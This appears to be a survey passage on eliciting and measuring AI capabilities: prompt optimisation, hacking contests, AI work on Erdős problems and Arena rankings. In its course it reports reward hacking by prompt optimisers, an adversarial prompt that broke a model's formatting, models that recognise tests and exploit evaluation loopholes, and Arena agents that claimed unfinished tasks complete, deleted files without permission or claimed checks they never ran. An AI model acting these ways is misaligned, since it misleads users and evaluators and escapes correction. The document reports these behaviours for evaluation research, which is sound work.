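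Automatic search depends heavily on the checker, because it keeps whatever scores well. When APE searched for instructions that make a model truthful, it found some that led the model to answer "No comment", which is truthful but useless. Ye and colleagues had PE2 work out a prompt for addition in base 8 without telling it that the base had changed. One of its prompts told the model to add 2 to the ordinary sum if both numbers were below 50, and 22 otherwise. This rule gives the correct base-8 answers for 5 + 6 (13) and 75 + 7 (104), but it gives 5 for 1 + 2 instead of 3.

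Automatic search can find prompts that get a high score by exploiting the checker, which is called reward hacking. Because the prompts are in plain language, people can sometimes spot the exploit by reading them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies reward hacking with GEPA, a prompt optimizer whose prompts can describe the exploit openly. A model can then remove those passages. Platforms that accept prompts from automatic search should have someone read the highest-scoring ones.

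A score can also mislead people. The expert in *The Prompt Report* told the model to flag only explicit statements of feeling trapped. This eventually helped raise F1, but clinical experts had found that people often express entrapment indirectly, so the instruction did not suit the task. DSPy scored higher without that instruction.

Without a way to check answers, people may do little better than software. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to improve a prompt for labelling the sentiment of tweets, without giving them an answer key. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the accuracy. DSPy was also unreliable when it had only the few labels participants had checked.

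Software can find weaknesses that people wouldn't think to look for. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. The instruction they found added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request, and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer. Few users would write such a prompt, so it is weak evidence against the claim that nearly every reasonable prompt works. But it exposes a problem with how the model follows formatting instructions.

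### Software that invents tasks

The methods so far begin with a task and a checker. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) has software propose the tasks. One model, the scientist, is given a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It then checks whether the task differs enough from the most similar earlier ones. If it does, another model, the subject, tries the task several times. The software records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

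With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. One task was to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o reversed and capitalised the words but didn't replace "dog". Human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, which was slightly too generous and less accurate on very difficult tasks.

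The scientist and the judge can share the subject's blind spots. Lu and colleagues present one task, in which GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views, as a surprising success in spatial reasoning. The task contradicts itself, because the front view is a square 4 units high topped by a triangle 3 units high, while the side view is only 5 units high in total. GPT-4o's answer, that the object was a pyramid with a height of 3 and a total height of 5, is also inconsistent. The automatic scoring didn't catch either problem.

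Running the same scientist model again produced a similar collection of tasks, but using a different model changed the collection noticeably. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, including kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. Such tasks can reveal unexpected abilities, but they are hard to score, and the collection doesn't show how often people need them. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better scientists and judges.

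A model can also play the user and write prompts that a person might send. These simulated prompts are cheap, but even natural-looking ones are useful for estimating typical performance only if they fail as often as real prompts and for similar reasons. The students in StudentEval left out requirements such as rounding to two decimal places. A model that has just read the full task description may include every requirement, which would make the estimated success rate too high. Researchers can test for this by collecting real and simulated prompts for the same tasks, then comparing their success rates and what information they leave out.

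### Searches that start from people's prompts

Many successful automatic searches build on prompts that people wrote. APE found its replacement for "Let's think step by step" by using correct solutions generated with that original sentence. Ye and colleagues started PE2 from a prompt of more than 5,000 tokens that experienced engineers had written for a commercial product, and PE2 raised F1 by 8 points. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), automatic search raised the accuracy of one handwritten grading prompt from 58% to 73%.

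The gain can also be small. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve a handwritten prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of tools. Two scores rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points, while the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens.

People can contribute more than a starting prompt. GEPA can use written explanations from human graders as feedback, which helps when a score alone doesn't show what went wrong. *The Prompt Report* concludes that combining automatic search with human revision worked best on its entrapment task.

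A crowdsourcing platform could start a GEPA search from many contributors' prompts by grouping them by approach and adding the best prompt from each group to GEPA's pool. GEPA would keep an unusual prompt if it solved an item that no other prompt solved, even if its average score was low. The platform would have to label each prompt as human or automatic, because automatic prompts would distort any estimate of how well the contributors did.

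## Open contests in which teams bring their own prompts and tools

In an open contest, each team chooses its own model, prompts and harness, and a fixed rule defines success. On a prompting platform, the organiser chooses the model and contributors change only the text. A contest prize pays for some of the effort, so a team may spend weeks on preparation that a volunteer on a website would skip. Contests are therefore useful to a risk assessor, but their results are weak evidence about typical users, who don't build harnesses.

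### Two hacking contests in 2025

The best-documented example comes from computer security. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, in each challenge, and a team gets it by finding and exploiting a weakness. The checker only has to compare the submitted string with the flag, so it doesn't mark answers wrongly as many benchmark checkers do.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two such contests with tracks for AI agents. Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which ran the tracks with the training company Hack The Box and also entered its own agents. The first contest, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours in March 2025, with 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, is a large annual event whose 2025 edition had 62 challenges.

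| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved, of 20 | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved, of 62 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

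In the first contest, 403 teams registered and 158 of them solved at least one challenge. CAI finished 20th, which puts it in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. In the second, 8,129 teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one challenge. CAI finished in the top 10.6% of registered teams and the top 21.5% of teams that solved at least one, which Petrov and Volkov report as 10% and 21%. Comparing CAI only with teams that solved a challenge is fairer, because many people register for an online contest and never seriously take part.

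The organisers chose challenges for the first contest so that their own React&Plan agent would solve about half. It solved 14 of the 20, and four other agents solved 19. The contest was therefore too easy to show the limits of the best agents, and only speed separated those four on the leaderboard. The top human teams kept pace with them. Some players on these teams told Petrov and Volkov that they were professionals who already knew the standard methods.

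The second contest was hard enough to give a rough estimate of the agents' limits. Hack The Box records how long a participant takes from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov estimate that AI agents solved half of the challenges that took the median participant about an hour. They call this reliable, but a 50% success rate would be too low for most people who depend on the result. The times are also imprecise, because they include breaks and leave out people who never found the flag.

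These results are now out of date. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to discover weaknesses in cryptography by July 2026, spending $100,000 on tokens.

### What the harness and the hours contributed

Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest but 5 of 62 in the second, a week later. Petrov and Volkov explain that its harness was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the new challenges required. Its failure on those roughly 41 challenges is almost no evidence about the model's ability, since a human expert without a connection to the target would have failed too.

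The missing connection doesn't explain the whole drop. About 21 challenges needed no external machine, and the agent solved at most five of those, or about a quarter. They were probably harder for it than the first contest's challenges, which the organisers had limited to two categories. Readers would need the result and requirements of each challenge to separate the two causes.

The teams put very different amounts of work into their agents. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness, while imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. Palisade used an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt for this kind of challenge. All three agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. CAI's extra hours may still have improved its agent, because no agent could score much above 19. CAI did far better than the other agents in the second, harder contest, but imperturbable did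 not enter, so it is unknown how a 17-hour agent would have done.

The prize pool also understates the cost of the work. Petrov and Volkov present $7,500 as a cheap way to find out what AI can do, but at only $20 an hour, the time spent on CAI's harness alone would have cost $10,000. The contest was cheap for the organisers because teams brought work they had done partly for other reasons.

### When evaluators score a model too low

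The case for paying outsiders rests on earlier tests in which other teams got much higher scores than the original evaluators. InterCode-CTF is a benchmark of hacking challenges, and its creators reported success rates of up to 40%. A Palisade team that included Petrov and Volkov reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work on the agent. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory error. Google's Project Naptime raised these to 100% and 76%, an improvement that Petrov and Volkov attribute to straightforward changes to the agent.

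Gains of this size can change a safety decision. But the examples don't show how often evaluators fall so far short, because Petrov and Volkov chose them to argue for contests.

An evaluation may miss an ability for reasons other than a weak harness. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A contest can correct for one evaluator's poor harness, because another team may build a better one. It helps less when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, since a hacking challenge with a hidden flag is recognisable as a test to anyone familiar with the format.

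### Attempts on the Erdős problems

The Erdős problems are a less formal open contest in mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions, some with cash prizes from $10 to several thousand dollars. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website, where anyone can post a solution. The site has no deadline or list of entrants, and people can use any model and prompts they like. By August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

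Many of the early AI solutions came from hobbyists and students. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, started giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They found that the model made little headway when told that a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check proposed solutions, repeating this until a solution looked workable. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new results, even though several companies were working on the same problems with stronger internal models.

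The companies soon caught up. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The leading mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

### How people checked the proofs

A hacking contest has a single check, but for an Erdős problem, people have to check whether the proof is correct, whether it answers the question Erdős meant, and whether someone had already found it.

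Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, can settle only the first question. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that a model had solved problem 333 by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. When Barreto posted a proof of problem 728 ten days later, the site's wording of the problem was vague and it was unclear what Erdős had intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving, could not find one this time.

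Google DeepMind's run on the whole list shows how much these checks matter. In December 2025, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report, an agent called Aletheia tried all 700 problems then marked as open. Its own checking step left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians could give a clear grade to 200 of them:

- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
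- 50 were technically correct but didn't address the intended problem, often because the wording, read literally, made it trivial.
- 13 were correct and addressed the intended problem. Eight of these had solutions in the literature already, and five appeared to be new.

Searching the literature and working out what a problem meant took the researchers more effort than checking the mathematics. They at one point counted nine new solutions, but the count later fell to five, none of which they judged enough for a research paper on its own. The five are 0.7% of the problems tried, though Aletheia may have discarded some correct answers, since people graded only those that passed its own check.

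Many other submissions have not had such scrutiny. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to check a proof were posting 100- to 200-page papers that AI had written and checked and no human had read.

### Unreported failures

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, started a community wiki to track AI's contributions to the problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries up to the end of June 2026. Some problems appear in more than one category:

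| AI contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| No significant human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| No significant human involvement, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| No significant human involvement, comparable work known beforehand | 37 |
| Significant human involvement | 116 |

These numbers can't be turned into a success rate. The wiki lists partial, incorrect and unverified results along with full solutions, and doesn't record how many problems people tried without making progress. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) says most public evidence of AI's mathematical ability has the same problem, because people announce their successes but not their failures.

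The public log *Problem Hunting with LLMs* tries to include both successful and failed attempts by models on open problems. Most of the attempts are by a Pro version of GPT-5.2, and the log labels attempts with terms such as "incorrect", "trivial" and "known". In January 2026, Tao (2026) used the log to estimate that the true success rate on Erdős problems was one or two percent, with successes concentrated among the easy ones. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate produces a steady supply of solutions to announce. The log is incomplete because contributors choose what to submit, and nobody has reviewed some of the entries.

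Companies' announcements have the same gap. Willison points out that when OpenAI presented ten advances in August 2026 at less than $2,000 each, it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For a larger release in October, OpenAI did disclose that it had posed about 4,000 problems. According to *From Solvers to Research*, that release's catalogue contained 719 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Dividing either number by 4,000 would not give a success rate, because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs, and one result may appear in several manuscripts. OpenAI also withdrew three manuscripts that month because they shared a sign error.

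### The same problems under fixed conditions

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned part of the list into a benchmark to get a proper success rate. Bloom picked the problems he considered hardest and most interesting, giving 68 statements that nobody had proved or disproved by August 2026. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, in the same harness and with limits of $300 and 72 hours, to write a proof or disproof that Lean accepted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, each solution costs about $10,000, including the failed attempts.

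The benchmark's fixed budget excluded one solution. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this during the benchmark run, but the researchers did not count the result because it cost $405. It would have counted as a success in an open contest.

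Adamczewski and Bloom also made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the harness. These brought the total solved to five of the 68 problems, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The model solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved two others in only one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts on 56 problems produced no solutions.

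According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Within weeks, two out of 68 had proved far too low as an estimate of the limit of what AI could do. Better elicitation doesn't fully explain the increase, because OpenAI used an unreleased model and Epoch AI's list includes every solution, whether or not AI was involved.

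The benchmark measures the success rate of one set-up, while the public record better indicates the most that anyone has achieved. Both can underestimate what the models can do. For example, a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, perhaps because the argument uses standard results not yet in Lean's library.

### Who deserves the credit

A successful entry combines a model, a harness and the people who made them work together. For problem 728, Quanta Magazine credits GPT-5.2 Pro with the solution and a second system, Harmonic's Aristotle, with certifying it, while *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* attributes the proof to Aristotle. Feng and colleagues, who include Barreto, write that the argument seems to have been inspired by earlier work of the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Barreto and Price had also worked out how to phrase the question.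 The proof shows that this combination could solve the problem, but not what any part could have done alone.

The hacking contests have a similar gap because their standings list agents but not the models inside them. An assessor deciding whether to release a particular model can't tell from the standings how much it would help an attacker.

Organisers could better estimate how much each part of the winning entry contributed by rerunning it with one part changed at a time. Suppose the entry solves 19 challenges, and the same model in a plain harness solves 18. The special harness then added very little. If the model solves only six in the plain harness, the special harness made most of the difference, and the organisers should try it with other models too. Entrants would have to hand over their software and name the model version, which organisers could make a condition of the prize.

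A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in OEIS Open, a test on unsolved conjectures about number sequences, neither a more capable harness nor an offline archive of mathematics papers improved accuracy over a basic agent. Palisade's agent, by contrast, lacked something that most of the challenges required. A better harness may therefore help most when it supplies an essential tool that the agent lacks.

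### Who enters

A contest finds the best available method only if capable people take part. Before the first hacking contest, Petrov and Volkov invited 14 groups, and two accepted. None of the nine security startups they approached accepted, although Petrov and Volkov had expected the publicity to attract them. One startup they had not invited asked to join, and three individuals volunteered. The paper names only two of these individuals' teams, so it may omit an unsuccessful attempt. In the second contest, the AI track had four agents from two teams, and three were Palisade's own. With so few entrants, the best result could be well below what a determined and well-funded group would achieve.

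The Erdős problems drew far more people, but they cover a narrow part of mathematics. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have suited language models better than other areas. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had not done anything interesting in category theory, a more abstract field. A long list of solved Erdős problems is therefore weak evidence of what language models can do in mathematics as a whole.

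### The risk of publicising dangerous abilities

Petrov and Volkov want funders to pay for AI tracks at some of the hundreds of hacking contests held each year. This would give governments regular updates on what attackers might be able to do. It would also pay people to build better hacking agents, and attackers could see from a public leaderboard which ones to copy.

In computer security, the benefits may still outweigh the risks. Human players already practise on artificial challenges of this kind, and defenders can use the same agents to find weaknesses before attackers do. Organisers can also publish the scores but keep the winning prompts and software private, or share them only with the model's developer and government testers. Withholding the entries makes it harder for others to verify the result, so an independent group with access should rerun the winning one.

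An open contest would be much harder to justify for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A contest to find the most effective prompt would pay people to produce the information that the safeguards are meant to withhold, and a leaked entry could not be recalled. A developer who wants outside help in this field can invite a few vetted experts and keep their attempts confidential, but would get fewer entrants and less varied methods.

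## How public chat services collect the prompts people choose to write

People bring their own work, questions and jokes to a public chat service, word them however they like, and usually get free use of a model in return. Their prompts are closer to ordinary use than prompts from a course or a contest, so they are better evidence about typical users. However, nobody has written a checker for these tasks, so the log records the prompt and the model's answer but rarely whether the answer was right.

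The best-known service of this kind is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. It was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, published in January 2026, visitors had cast 50 million votes on text, images, video and other outputs in a matter of months.

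### One conversation on Arena

Suppose a visitor to Arena types "what is bigger, 9.11 or 9.8", a question people often use to test new models. Two unnamed models answer side by side. One gives a neatly formatted explanation of why 9.11 is bigger, and the other just writes "9.8". The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Arena then reveals the models' names. According to its *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count toward the rankings.

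If the visitor continues the conversation, the site draws two new models and gives both of them the winning answer. After a tie or a vote that both answers were bad, each new model receives the previous answer that appeared on its side of the screen. LMArena (2025) found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session had at least 118 votes.

Later votes are harder to interpret because the models are continuing a conversation that other models helped write. Gemini models won less often after the first vote, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro was much smaller when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model.

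According to its *How It Works*, Arena collects each prompt when the visitor submits it, so it also has prompts that never led to a vote. It removes repeated greetings before calculating the rankings, and uses software to remove personal and sensitive details before sharing any data. Arena shares some conversations with model developers and some in public datasets, and keeps the rest.

Arena's promises about public release have become vaguer. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, promised to release 20% of the vote data periodically, with the prompts and answers. It also promised to include data on models that had never been on the leaderboard, under the label "anonymous". Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentions only "portions" of the data. Arena's FAQ says it doesn't release full conversation logs, although LMArena's 2025 release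 of 140,000 conversations includes them.

### What a vote measures

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the results. If R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of two models, then on Arena's scale

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

so a model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between the two.

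Visitors vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one. Someone who doesn't know whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger may well choose the answer with the neater explanation. Arena can adjust its ratings for length and formatting, and in July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that also accounts for factual accuracy. For some prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, preference may be the best measure available.

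Votes also don't measure a model's success rate. A model can win with a poor answer if the other is worse, or lose with a good answer if the other is better. The option to mark both answers as bad records some failures, but it misses every bad answer that was paired with a good one.

### Agent sessions

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models on longer jobs. In Agent Mode, a user asks for something like a website or a research report, and a single model plans the work and uses tools such as web search and a command line. By 13 August, its agent ranking covered 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models (Arena, 2026). By 22 November, its coding ranking alone covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models, according to Arena's *Coding Index* (2026).

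As Arena explains, the site assigns a model to each session at random and compares its results with those of the average model. Users never learn which model they had. Suppose users confirm success on 60% of tasks with model A, 50% with B and 40% with C. The average is 50%, so A's net improvement on this measure is 10 points. Random assignment is a major advantage over ordinary chat logs, where the strongest model's success rate will be too low if people save their hardest work for it.

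The ranking began with five measures. By 18 November 2026, Arena had reduced them to four, with equal weight:

- Task completion is how often users confirm that the task is done.
- Praise versus complaint compares explicit praise with explicit complaints during a task.
- Steerability is how often the model's next response satisfies a user who has just corrected it.
- Bash reliability is how quickly the model recovers after its own mistake makes a command fail. Bash is a program for running typed commands.

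Bash reliability is the only measure that doesn't depend on the user's reaction. Arena used to call task completion "confirmed success", which was more accurate because the user decides whether the task is done. Someone who can't read code may approve a program with a serious fault. Arena has also found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and if the user believes the agent, the task counts as a success.

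Random assignment doesn't fully remove bias from the steerability score, because the score covers only the cases where users corrected the model. Users may have to correct a weak model on easy tasks but a strong one only on hard tasks. The strong model could then get a lower score even if it is better at following corrections. Arena had a similar problem when measuring cost. People hold longer sessions with some models, and later tasks in a session cost more, so Arena counts at most the first three tasks of each session.

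In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which can detect failures in agent sessions even when the user approves of the result. It measures three kinds of failure: acting beyond what the user asked for or allowed, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming that an unfinished task is complete. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

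### How many prompts are new

A steady supply of new prompts makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. An embedding model turned each prompt into a vector, and the researchers compared the vectors using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, have a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. After reading examples, the researchers decided to count two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was 0.7 or higher. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from an earlier day.

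Arena also gives a figure of 80%, which it calculates differently. It first removes prompts that the same user repeated on the same day, then compares each remaining prompt with all earlier ones, including those from the same day. The explanation is inconsistent, because Arena gives 65% both as the share of prompts that people had sent before and as the share that were unique before this removal.

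The arithmetic suggests that 65% of the prompts were unique, so 35 of every 100 would be duplicates. If 60% of those duplicates were same-day repeats by the same user, removing these 21 would leave 79 prompts, of which 65, or 82%, would be unique. If 65% of the prompts had been duplicates instead, the same calculation would give only 57%.

Most prompts in 2024 were new by either method, but only in the sense that they differed from earlier prompts on Arena. A request to fix a Python program can count as new even if thousands of people have asked for similar repairs, so a high share of new prompts doesn't show that the collection has good coverage.

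Duplicate prompts included greetings such as "hi", which made up 2.1% of the data, and test riddles, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". People send these riddles when a new model comes out, and the share of new prompts dropped sharply in August 2024 after an update to GPT-4o. Riddles are poor evidence of typical use because people choose ones that earlier models got wrong. They also become less useful as tests once they are famous, because developers can train on the answers.

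### Collections that researchers can download

Three older collections show how much the recruitment method matters. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave users free access to OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, if they agreed to have their conversations collected and published. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited people through a paid research panel. The table compares these collections with LMArena's 2025 release.

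| Collection | Contributors | What they received | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors from about 210,000 IP addresses | Free use of 25 models | 1 million conversations, with the model, language and moderation labels |
| WildChat | Visitors from about 205,000 IP addresses | Free use of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 1 million conversations, with the time, approximate location and a scrambled IP address |
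| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Payment | 8,011 conversations, with ratings and a survey of each person |
| LMArena, 2025 | Arena visitors | Free use of many models | 140,000 conversations, with votes, session order and category labels |

WildChat's scrambled IP addresses let researchers group conversations that probably came from the same person. They can see, for example, whether someone who got a poor answer came back later with a better prompt. But people in an office may share one address, and one person may use several, so the number of addresses may differ from the number of contributors. WildChat has no user votes on answers, so researchers have to judge success from the conversation itself.

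A 2025 release expanded WildChat to about 4.7 million conversations, including some with OpenAI's early reasoning models. The freely available version, which leaves out conversations that software flagged as toxic, has about 3.2 million.

PRISM is much smaller but has far better information about its contributors. Each person answered questions about their background and what they wanted from a model, then had up to six conversations with models and rated their answers from 1 to 100. Researchers can therefore study whether people of different ages or from different countries prefer different models, which they can't do with an anonymous log.

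However, PRISM participants were free to choose the topic in only some of their conversations. The others were meant to be about values or controversial subjects. This means PRISM isn't a sample of ordinary tasks, and it is better suited to studying disagreements between people than to estimating how often a model succeeds at everyday work.

*ShareChat* (2025) collects about 143,000 conversations from links that people had made public on five services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These people were not using a research site, so no offer from researchers affected who took part. But people choose which conversations to share, and they may prefer impressive or funny ones, so a success rate from this collection could be too high or too low.

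Researchers can send these prompts to newer models, but this works best for the first message in a conversation, because a later message may correct a mistake that a newer model would not have made.

### Who writes the prompts

People who visit a site for comparing AI models are not typical of everyone who uses AI. Zhao and colleagues warned that WildChat probably overrepresents people who work with computers, because they were more likely to find it on Hugging Face. They also thought its anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss subjects they would avoid elsewhere. Arena's FAQ describes its users as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no numbers for each group.

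Language is easier to measure. LMArena's 2025 data had prompts in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. Suppose that a model succeeds on 90% of English prompts and 70% of the others. If 55% of the prompts in a collection are in English, its overall success rate is

0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 70 = 81%

For a company whose customers write only 20% of their prompts in English, the expected rate is

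0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 70 = 74%

Researchers can correct for this kind of skew by weighting each language by its share among the people they care about. They can correct only for characteristics the log records. The correction also works only if French speakers on Arena ask for the same sorts of things as French speakers elsewhere, which may not be true.

Occupation is harder to correct for. In November 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced separate leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, and one for expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5% of the total. These categories describe the prompt, not its author. A question about a drug's side effects could come from a doctor, a patient or a student, who would word it differently and need different answers.

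### Private tests and the leaderboard

Developers want a high rank on Arena, which affects what the data can show. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Those companies could test many unreleased variants of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Singh, Nan and colleagues still agree that large-scale evaluation by users can be valuable if done right.

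Picking the best variant inflates the score for the same reason that picking the best of fifty prompts does. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes per variant. With 1,000 votes, a model that wins about half its battles has a win rate with a standard error of √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore lead the average by about 22 points through luck alone. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

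LMArena replied that any developer may submit more models for testing, so a company that submits fewer isn't being treated unfairly. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use.

Arena's current policy removes much of the luck from a model's score. If a developer releases a model after a private test, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. These new votes work like the unused questions in a test of prompts. A company that tests more variants still has an advantage, because it can learn which tone and length Arena's visitors like best. The variant it chooses may then get a high rating because visitors do prefer it, without being more capable.

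Llama 4 shows how large this effect can be. An experimental version that Meta tuned for conversation reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but the version Meta released to the public ranked around 30th. If a model gets a score before release, Arena now requires its developer to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and removes the score if it is not. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw any of them before its test is finished.

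Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed its data. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. A company that receives more conversations learns more about what visitors ask for and which answers they prefer, and can use this to prepare its next model. LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures.

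Arena also earns money from companies that it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, from selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that any company has bought a higher rank. Arena has published its ranking code and some of the data, so outsiders can check the calculation, but not whether the unpublished votes would give the same result. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private variants and barring developers from withdrawing scores.

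### Personal details in released prompts

People include private information in prompts because the task often requires it. Someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord may paste in the whole letter, including names and an address. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) looked for personal details in WildChat and found identifying information in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests it examined. Many conversations also covered sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences and drug use, which software won't detect by searching for names and phone numbers.

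Arena advises users not to include sensitive information and de-identifies conversations before sharing them. These steps reduce the privacy risk but can't eliminate it. For example, a prompt about a dispute at a small hospital might identify its author to colleagues even if it contains no names.

Removing details from a prompt can also change the task. LMSYS-Chat-1M replaces many names with placeholders such as NAME_1. A model may correctly answer a question about a novelist when the prompt includes the real name, but be unable to answer when it includes only the placeholder. Researchers who rerun released prompts should leave out such cases, or the model will fail because the prompt is missing a name that the original included.

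In October 2026, Arena began letting users connect Agent Mode to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. An agent session can now involve messages from people who have never visited Arena or agreed to its terms.

### Training on the prompts

Once a collection of prompts is public, developers can train on it. This may make models better for ordinary users, which Arena gives as a reason for sharing feedback with developers. But training on the prompts also makes them less useful as a test.

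Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark made from Arena prompts. The model's win rate against a reference model was 23.5% without any Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The model had learned to give answers that suited Arena's prompts, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not improve.

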